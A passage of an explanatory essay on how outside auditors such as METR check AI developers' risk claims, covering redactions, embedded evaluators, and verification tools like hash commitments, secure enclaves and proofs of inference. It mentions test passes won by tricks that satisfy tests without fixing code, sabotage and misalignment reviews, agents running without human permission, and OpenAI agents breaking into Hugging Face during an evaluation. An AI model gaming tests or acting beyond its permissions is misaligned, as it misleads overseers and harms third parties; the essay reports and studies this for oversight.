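1. The developer and the auditor sign an access agreement. It lets the auditor read the score table and all 200 transcripts, and sets out who may publish what.
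2. The auditor writes a private report with all the confidential details. It finds that 10 of the 124 passes came from tricks that satisfied the tests without repairing the program, so the score should be 57%, not 62%.
3. The developer requests redactions. It wants to remove the transcripts of the ten tricks because they show how its scaffold works. The auditor can object, but the agreement decides who prevails.
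4. The auditor writes a redaction statement, which tells readers whether the developer removed anything and whether the conclusions depend on it.
5. The auditor publishes the report, usually after the developer has checked a draft for mistakes.

Readers of the public version learn that the score should be 57%, but they cannot read the ten transcripts to judge whether each shows a trick or an unusual but valid repair. They do know from the redaction statement that the correction rests on evidence they cannot see.

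A redaction statement reveals no trade secrets, and it puts some pressure on the developer because heavy redaction is itself newsworthy. But it covers only what the developer removed from the auditor's text, not any confidential evidence the auditor may have left out from the start. A report with no redactions can therefore still rest on documents the public cannot read.

### METR's first reviews of Anthropic

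METR began the series by reviewing Anthropic's argument that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR its unredacted risk report, a critique by its own staff and sample data from earlier tests. Anthropic also answered questions in writing and in interviews. METR asked, for example, whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report. METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions its verdict would depend on. It published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

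Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in its own report. METR considered what the redactions covered, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions small and, on balance, justified. Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, so readers knew the rest of the text was complete.

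One redaction concerned the evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the redacted evidence. The public report then disclosed that METR had used Anthropic's estimate of the increase in effective compute, but it omitted the number. Effective compute is the computation a model would have needed with unchanged algorithms.

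The private exchange also improved Anthropic's report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published review listed nine minor and three significant ones. Readers benefit from such corrections but lose a record of what the company first got wrong. METR dealt with this in its next two reviews by publishing two versions of each. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, one version covered the report of 11 February and the other a revision of 3 March, with an appendix on the differences. METR had seen five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public report and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

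In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Someone who saw only a summary of the survey could hardly have caught that mistake.

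METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence outside the report, including its own tests of the model. It concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate, and it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on that evidence alone.

This review also shows how a company can withhold evidence without redacting anything. Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal evaluations, internal monitoring and the survey, but only summarised their results. Because Anthropic had no specific redactions it wanted comments on, METR did not review whether leaving out the underlying data was appropriate.

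### The four-company pilot

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could run without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and shared information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which confidential facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

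The companies had no right to approve the public report itself. They received a draft as notice a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. Under some earlier arrangements, METR needed companies' approval to publish.

Until a company approved the release of its information, it could also leave the pilot without any announcement. Suppose that five companies join such an exercise and one leaves after reading a damaging private report. The public report then covers four companies with acceptable results, and readers never learn that there was a fifth. The published findings can all be accurate and still make the industry look safer than it is. Nothing suggests that this happened in METR's pilot, but readers can't rule it out.

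Companies could also redact or anonymise any confidential information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

METR disclosed its compromises. It wanted to keep good relations with the companies, so it objected only to redactions it thought especially important. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, whereas PROMISE researchers published their data largely so that others could compare methods.

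### An investigation after an incident

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation was much narrower than the pilot. Three researchers had six days to work on seven agreed questions.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, uses the investigation as an example of how much an auditor can publish. She says METR described its methods in an appendix but did not share its prompts or code. Software engineers would call that an incomplete replication package. Cotra still thinks a careful reader can interpret the evidence about as well as she can.

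This kind of investigation has an advantage over a review of a company's own report because the auditor gathers evidence on particular events instead of starting from the company's argument. But when the list of agreed questions is short, the auditor may have neither the time nor the right to pursue an important problem that falls outside it.

### The terms of late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to do so with a team from METR. The team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). They can publish their conclusions without a company veto (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*,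 2026), but Anthropic can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also works with the research group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Its evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

Five days later METR published a review written under older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions.

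Even an unused veto may influence a reviewer who expects the company to use it, and readers cannot detect that influence. In this case, Jurkovic and colleagues were still openly critical, calling the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought less of Anthropic's monitoring than the public evidence alone would suggest, because they had seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public.

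In mid-November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

The table compares these terms with those of METR's largest assessment of Anthropic, which it published on 5 November.

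| Engagement | What the auditor could see | The company's power over publication | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal critique, sample data, interviews | Anthropic redacted its own report and kept its checklist answers private | Small passages, each marked; METR found them justified |
| METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Five passages missing from the public report; answers to more than two dozen questions | Anthropic redacted its own report | The five passages |
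| METR's review of Anthropic's research automation claim, May 2026 | The risk report and additional confidential material | Anthropic chose which evidence to include in its own report | No marked passages, but Anthropic only summarised much of the evidence |
| METR's four-company pilot, May 2026 | Internal models, their written reasoning, confidential information | No approval of the report; redaction of confidential information; silent exit | Some supporting details, not all of them noted |
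| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claim, October 2026 | The private risk report only | Veto and unlimited redaction | Nothing |
| Anthropic's terms for METR's embedded team, October 2026 | Access similar to an employee's | No veto; narrow redactions | Depends on the report |
| METR's assessment of AI progress at Anthropic, November 2026 | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Redaction of any non-public information | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
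| OpenAI's four embedded assessors, November 2026 | Depends on the agreed scope | Redaction of confidential information; requests for delay | Depends on the report |

Auditors have gained more access since 2025, and companies have given up some of their power to block a report outright, but the share of important evidence that reaches the public has not grown. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, which used a single confidential document, and removed the most from the November assessment, which went much deeper. An auditor with more access has more to tell the public but also sees more that the company wants to protect.

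### METR's November assessment of Anthropic

METR wanted to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of better AI. If so, each new model could help build the next one faster, leaving less time for safety work and for governments to respond.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full time for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

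METR saw internal data that included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each area, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). It also examined staffing figures and employee surveys. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

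METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and answers. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is a judgment based on all the evidence, and not everyone on the team necessarily shared it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the estimate to "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

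The main published measurement behind it is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that these scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval allows for chance variation under METR's preferred method, but other reasonable methods gave ratios from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

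METR also guesses, with great uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

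### What Anthropic redacted and what a reader can still check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report's redaction statement, METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that might help rival developers move faster.

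The risk of speeding up AI development is a stronger reason for redaction than ordinary trade secrecy. If development is already moving dangerously fast, publishing a method for moving faster could harm everyone. But the same reason would justify redacting much of the evidence that matters most here. To show that a company has become faster, an auditor has to describe what the company now does differently, and a rival could copy it. A right to redact for this reason will therefore remove more evidence from an audit of AI progress than from, say, an audit of how a company handles whistleblowers.

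METR partly made up for the redactions with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The report describes every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions, either in that table or elsewhere, so readers can see roughly where the gaps are. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

How much a reader can check depends on the conclusion:

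- The estimate of 1.9 is the easiest to examine. Readers can look at the scores of Anthropic's released models and see how the choice of method changes the ratio. But the case for a lasting acceleration depends on unreleased models. With only the public ones, Mowshowitz notes, a reader could argue that there was one jump, at a model called Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. Published data points for the internal models count against this reading, but outsiders cannot test those models to confirm their scores.
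- The conclusion that computing power does not explain the acceleration is harder to check. METR had Anthropic's internal figures, and Anthropic counts such figures among its commercially sensitive information.
- The estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration is a judgment that draws partly on interviews and confidential data. Readers can compare it with other companies' reports but cannot repeat it.
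- The finding about bottlenecks is the least open to checking, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz.

An outsider with the score table from the 200-task test could at least recompute the 62%. Here, readers can do something similar for one of the four conclusions. They could also attempt a replication with new data. A month later, Anthropic published its pretraining loss curve, which gives readers another measure of the company's progress, though the company produced that measure too.

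Mowshowitz thinks METR published the case it was allowed to make and that the redacted evidence supports a stronger one. That may be right, since METR found the redacted evidence more informative. But METR also reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Other experts might have interpreted it differently. More readers would help most when the evidence is ambiguous, but very few people could read this evidence.

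### The public and private risk reports

On the same day, METR published a companion review of what Anthropic wrote about automated research in its August risk report. METR had both the private and public versions, so it could compare what Anthropic told the public with what it told its auditor.

According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged in its public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two, while its private report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

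The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate, but it left out the uncertainty. A factor of 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, and measurements of this kind are much less precise than that. METR's interval for the growth of Anthropic's index runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Anyone who read only the public report would have concluded that Anthropic was confident the factor was below 2, when Anthropic was unsure.

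METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra went further after reading METR's assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, writing that the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted by Mowshowitz).

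This comparison is the best argument for giving auditors private access. Readers could not have found the problem in the public report, and outsiders could not have replicated the work because they could not use the models. The comparison was useful only because METR could publish it. Anthropic had the right to redact the figures from the private report but did not, so readers learned of the 1.97.

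### Who should control what auditors publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two days later, Anthropic announced terms that did not include a veto. Reuters also reported that the discussions had changed quickly, so the companies' earlier demands may not match what they signed.

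The companies worry that evaluators who work inside one developer could carry its secrets to another. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would reduce leaks, but there are few qualified evaluators, and someone who has seen only one company cannot judge whether its practices are unusually good or bad. Staff may also speak less openly to evaluators if other employees are watching.

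METR limits what its own people know by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

Such measures can stop leaks, but they don't determine what a public report should include. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. METR's November assessment is an example. OpenAI promised Apollo that it would not remove findings merely for being unfavourable, but such a promise does not help much when the company can redact the supporting facts, which readers need to evaluate the findings.

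Cotra argues that auditors should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers generally have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but they should not have to trust its judgment on difficult scientific questions. She gives three reasons:

- Developers mostly learn about one another's safety methods from public documents, because legal and social obstacles make private exchanges difficult. Current documents rarely have enough detail for another company to copy a method.
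- Scientists outside the companies could take part in setting safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe too, but gain much less than company employees do from rapid development.
- Other experts could judge the evaluators. If an auditor publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it did a good job, and a company can hire a friendly one.

Cotra's argument, published six weeks before METR's assessment of Anthropic, is close to the sharing norm in software engineering. The assessment fell well short of that norm because readers had to rely on METR's judgment for the most important evidence. Cotra accepts that redactions to protect intellectual property will prevent full transparency.

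The third reason matters more because critics doubt that METR is independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, because a regulator does not need the bank's goodwill to stay.

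Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

The objection about money is weaker in METR's case. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, and in August it reported funding commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. But it accepts free access to models from AI companies and cannot do this work without their permission. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not depend operationally on the company they evaluate, but an embedded team that uses the company's computers, offices and internal tools can hardly avoid some dependence.

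In its reviews of October 2025 and of May, October and November 2026, METR agreed each time with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low. It also criticised the company's evidence, twice calling it inadequate in strong terms, and published a discrepancy that embarrassed Anthropic. An honest auditor would produce this record if the risk was low, but so might one that felt free to criticise details but hesitated to reject the conclusion. Readers could tell which by examining the evidence, but the redactions largely prevent this.

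A second auditor with the same access would help, especially if the developer had not chosen it. Two auditors who reached the same conclusion separately would be more convincing than one, and a disagreement would show that the answer depended on judgment. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stresses that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, so she has an interest in the terms. But repeatable tests would also let a new auditor check an old one's work. For that, METR would have to keep its prompts, code and private report in a form the next auditor could use, and the developer would have to let that auditor see them.

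## Checking a result without releasing its data

Results from public data or an open-weight model can show that a testing method works, but they don't verify a closed model's score. To check that score, someone has to use the confidential material without the developer controlling the outcome. Economists and medical researchers rely on trusted people for this. Some newer methods use mathematics and specially built chips for part of the work.

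### Restricted data in economics

Many economists study tax records, company accounts or other files that they are not allowed to share. The American Economic Association (AEA), which publishes several of the field's leading journals, has had a data and code policy since 2005. Under its current *Data and Code Availability Policy*, the AEA publishes a paper only if people other than the authors can access its data and code. Authors who cannot publish their data must explain why, and an offer to supply it "upon request" is generally not acceptable if the authors decide who gets it. Authors also tell the AEA's Data Editor whether the editor or an outside replicator can have a private copy.

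If a contract seems to forbid even a private copy, the AEA Data Editor supplies a model letter asking the data's owner to allow a copy just for the check. According to the Data Editor's *Using Restricted-Access Data*, staff keep the files in separate storage and delete them afterwards.

Sometimes an outside replicator who already has access to the data checks the result. The AEA's *Policy and Protocol on Third-Party Verifications* tells replicators to take no code or instructions directly from the author. They download the replication package, follow its written instructions, judge whether a stranger could find and obtain the data, and report to the Data Editor, disclosing any contact with the author. In its reviews of Anthropic, by contrast, METR relied partly on interviews with Anthropic's staff and their written answers. Such exchanges help an auditor interpret the evidence, but they make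 it harder to tell whether the documents are complete enough for anyone else.

France has a specialised service, cascad, for checking results that rely on confidential data. Its founders, Christophe Pérignon and colleagues, described the process in *Science* in 2019. A reviewer can enter the secure data centre that holds French official statistics, rerun an economist's code there and issue a certificate, all without the data leaving the centre.

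A frontier developer could allow the same kind of check. In the 200-task test, a replicator would sit at the developer's computers, run the grader over the stored transcripts and see whether the analysis script gives 62%. But an economist's confidential data often come from a tax authority or statistics office, which has no stake in the paper. The developer produces its own transcripts, so getting 62% again would not tell the replicator whether the transcripts are genuine.

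### Medical data and promises to share

Medical researchers have to protect patients' privacy, so many deposit trial data in controlled-access repositories such as Vivli and Yale University's YODA Project. An outside researcher submits a proposal, signs an agreement and usually analyses the data on the repository's secure platform.

Many authors do not share their data even when journals require it. Florian Naudet and colleagues reported in *The BMJ* in 2018 that they had sought the data from 37 trials in two medical journals with strict sharing rules. They obtained data for 17 and fully reproduced the main results of 14 of those. Sharing is much rarer when authors have only promised it. In 2022 Mirko Gabelica, Ružica Bojčić and Livia Puljak reported that they had requested data from nearly 1,800 biomedical papers whose authors had said they would share it. About 7% of those authors supplied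 it.

A developer's offer to show its evidence to "qualified researchers" on request therefore deserves little weight if the developer alone decides who qualifies. The 14 successful reanalyses out of 17 also suggest that the main difficulty in medicine is getting the data, whereas in software engineering it is often getting the package to run.

Medical researchers can also send the model to the hospital that holds the data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites MedPerf, a platform that tests medical AI on patient records that stay inside the hospital. The hospital sees the model, which a frontier developer would not accept without further protection.

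### Committing to a test in advance

A developer can prove that it did not alter a test after seeing the results, without publishing the test. It needs a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. A common one, SHA-256, produces a fingerprint of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to create two files with the same fingerprint.

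For the 200-task test, the procedure would be:

1. The developer puts the task items, grader and analysis script in one file and adds a long random number.
2. It computes the file's fingerprint and posts it in a public log that someone else runs.
3. It runs the test and announces 62%.
4. It gives the file to an auditor, or publishes it after retiring the test.
5. The auditor computes the fingerprint again and compares it with the one in the log.

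The random number prevents guessing, which matters most for short files. If a developer published the fingerprint of a score without a random number, a rival could compute the fingerprints of all 201 possible scores, from 0 to 200, and see which one matched.

A match shows that the file existed on the logged date and has not changed since, so the developer cannot have later removed difficult tasks or rewritten the analysis to improve the score. The auditor still has to trust that the developer used this file in the test and that the log's date is right. The auditor also needs to see every fingerprint the developer posted, because the developer could commit to ten analysis plans and reveal only the most favorable one. The method requires almost no resources and works for a model of any size.

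### Drawing transcripts at random

Commitments also let an auditor check a sample instead of everything. Suppose the developer has wrongly marked 10 of its 200 transcripts as passes, so the correct score is 57%. The developer commits to each transcript and its mark by posting 200 fingerprints. The auditor draws transcripts at random only after the fingerprints are posted, then checks them against their fingerprints and grades them again.

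If K of N transcripts have the wrong mark and the auditor draws n of them, the probability of finding at least one error is

P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that every error is among the transcripts the auditor did not draw. With 51 draws, it is

C(190, 51) / C(200, 51) = 149/200 × 148/199 × … × 140/191 ≈ 0.049

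so the auditor finds at least one error with a probability of about 95%. An auditor who is only worried about false passes can draw from the 124 passes alone, and then needs just 31 transcripts for the same probability.

The developer must commit before it learns which 51 transcripts the auditor wants. Otherwise, it could correct those and leave the other errors in place. The auditor should also choose the transcripts by a method the developer cannot predict, such as rolling dice.

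Small numbers of errors are much harder to find. If two of the 200 marks are wrong, an auditor who samples 51 has only a 45% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one is wrong, the auditor would have to read 190 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding it. Finding no errors in a sample of 51 is still good evidence that fewer than ten marks are wrong, and therefore that the 62% is accurate to within about five points.

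The auditor must be able to recognise a wrong mark, and must trust that the model really wrote the transcripts. If the developer invented some before committing to them, every fingerprint would match. Rerunning randomly chosen tasks on the model is one way to look for invented transcripts, but it is much less sensitive. In the 200-task test, luck decides half of the tasks, so even an honest developer's marks will often differ from those in the rerun. If the auditor reruns 51 tasks, the difference between the old and new scores has a standard error of

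√(0.25 / 51) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points

where 0.25 is the variance of the difference on an average task. Ten invented passes would raise the score by five points, and the auditor would usually miss them.

The rerun would be much better at detecting invented transcripts if the model repeated its work exactly, because a single differing word could then expose one. A commenter on the LessWrong post *a system overview for near term low trust ии compute* explains that this is difficult because the mathematical libraries, the communication between chips and all custom code must behave identically each time, and any software update can break the match. Engineers have made a single model do this as a demonstration, but the commenter thinks requiring it across a company's whole fleet of machines would be a "stack-wide re-engineering nightmare".

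### Running private tests on a private model

A secure enclave is a sealed environment inside a computer that hides its contents even from the computer's owner. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when it shuts down. It also computes fingerprints of the enclave's software and signs them with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip, producing a statement called an attestation. An outsider compares these fingerprints with those of public source code and sends data only if they match.

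Two parties who distrust each other can use an enclave to compute something together. Trask and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that reads both balances, outputs which person is richer and deletes everything. Each checks the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running that program, then sends in a balance.

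An AI evaluation is harder to arrange because the code itself may be secret. The system that Trask and colleagues describe works as follows:

1. One side rents the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other advantage.
2. Both sides check the attestation.
3. The developer uploads the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator uploads the task items and the evaluation code.
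4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts of its own, as long as an automatic check confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
5. After both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should have them.

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first use of this system on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. One evaluator, the non-profit auditor AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used prompts from the reserve of the AILuminate safety benchmark. These prompts, which no model had processed before, covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's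 AI safety institute ran a separate set of prompts on harmful content in Singapore.

AVERI's staff graded the model's responses. Google could not see the responses either, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. This keeps the test reusable, but a developer that disputes a grade has no transcript to support its objection. The two sides could let a third party settle such disputes, or release a few responses after retiring the prompts.

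The pilot still required a lot of trust in Google. An enclave is supposed to stay private unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer work together against the user. Here Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders could not rebuild all of the enclave's system software to check its fingerprints. Google's engineers also found it too difficult to run Gemini on only open-source components, so some of the code could be neither inspected nor automatically checked. AVERI knew about the proprietary code and accepted the arrangement. The pilot therefore protects well against prompts accidentally leaking into training data, but less well against a developer determined to read them. Running the enclave on a rival company's cloud would remove part of the problem.

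Even if the prompts stay hidden, the model tested in the enclave may not be the one customers use. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for verifying that they match. The enclave publishes a signed record containing the score and fingerprints of the model, the audit code and the test data. When customers later use the model, a second enclave checks the model's fingerprint against the record and attaches an attestation to each reply. A customer can then confirm that the reply came from the model that got the published score, without seeing the weights or the test.

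The design requires trust in the hardware manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such hardware. Running the audit on several manufacturers' chips would let readers choose which result to believe. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that it would also increase the risk of a leak, because an attacker would need to break only one of the chips to get the secrets.

Secure hardware also does little good if nobody checks how a company uses it. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a campaign that planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to these providers, disconnected three of them, apparently including one that runs only on secure hardware. Three companies are too small a sample to judge secure hardware. Miller recommends that providers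 keep public logs of their attestations and code, so that auditors can check what ran on a given day.

The same software can give an outsider limited use of training data. EleutherAI's *third party evals* describes a project with OpenMined to run a custom evaluation on a non-public training data set without revealing its contents. An auditor might use such a system to search a frontier developer's training data for copies of test items.

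### Proving which model wrote a reply

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and want to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ without naming the colours. Your friend hides the balls, swaps them or leaves them in place, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, you could only guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so 20 correct answers are convincing, and your friend still does not know which ball is red.

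For a language model, the statement to be proved is that a particular set of weights produced a particular reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which serves as their fingerprint. For each request, it computes a proof from the weights, the prompt and the reply. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof on an ordinary processor without learning anything about the weights. Hash functions replace the back-and-forth questions, so the proof is a file that people can check at any time.

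Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. According to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), the commitment takes about 39 minutes to compute and covers some 16 million requests. One H100, a data-centre graphics processor, can then prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is an 18.78 MB file that takes about 17 seconds to check.

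Someone checking a result has to trust the mathematics and the checking program, but not the developer, the cloud company or the maker of the chips. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol does what it should and to write one of its two checking programs. However, Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The program that creates the proofs has not been formally checked. An error in it should not make a sound checking program accept a false proof, but could leak information about the weights.

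FlashProve cannot yet verify the 200-task test because it handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, and reading files and repairing programs takes far more. This limit is a bigger obstacle than computing time. If each transcript contained 50,000 tokens and proving time grew only in proportion to length, which is optimistic, one H100 could prove all 200 in about 25 hours.

Even 200 valid proofs would not establish the 62% score. A proof covers what the model wrote in response to a given input, but much of an agent's input comes from the programs it runs, and the developer could tamper with their output. The developer could also run the model on each task three times and submit proofs for only the best attempt. In the example, that would produce a score of 81% with a valid proof for every reply. To prevent this, the auditor would need to fix the model's random choices in advance or make the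 developer account for every attempt.

### What the checks cost

All of these systems are prototypes or pilots, and their costs vary widely. In *EnclaveX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of secure hardware separately from any evaluation. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute that preceded the Gemini pilot.

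| System | Model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave trial, 2024 | GPT-2, with five rows of test data | 28 minutes in all, including 71 seconds of transfer and computing |
| Attestable Audits, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, compressed, on ordinary processors | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor |
| EnclaveX, 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B on an H200 graphics processor | 35–63% fewer tokens per second |
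| Double-blind evaluation, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an H100 | Less than 5% extra computing, according to a 2023 post by the chip's maker |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 72–94 times the graphics processor time of an ordinary reply |

The figure of less than 5% looks low next to the EnclaveX measurements. The gap may depend on the workload, since Schambach and colleagues used a small model and short texts, and the slowdown shrank as they processed more requests at once. Even running at half speed would be acceptable for an occasional audit, but the slowdown would matter much more to a developer that wanted to protect every customer's reply this way.

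Attestable Audits cost about 48 times as much as ordinary use, mainly because the enclave could not use a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect newer hardware to reduce this to about five times. They also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 58.9% to 51.4%. An attested score for a compressed model is therefore a poor substitute for the original's score.

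People's time may be a bigger constraint than computing. In the 2024 trial, the participants spent nearly all of the 28 minutes agreeing on the computation, although they were on the same call and none of the material was secret. In the Gemini pilot, Trask and colleagues again found that legal agreements and code review delayed the work more than the hardware did. Larger models will add technical problems, because the pilot used a single graphics processor and the largest models need many, with encrypted connections between them.

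FlashProve's overhead is too high for a developer to prove every reply, but it could prove a random sample. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the computation that proofs require. Developers also have their own reasons to pay for such tools. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that verifiable inference protects a company against insiders who tamper with its models.

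### Faults that none of these methods detect

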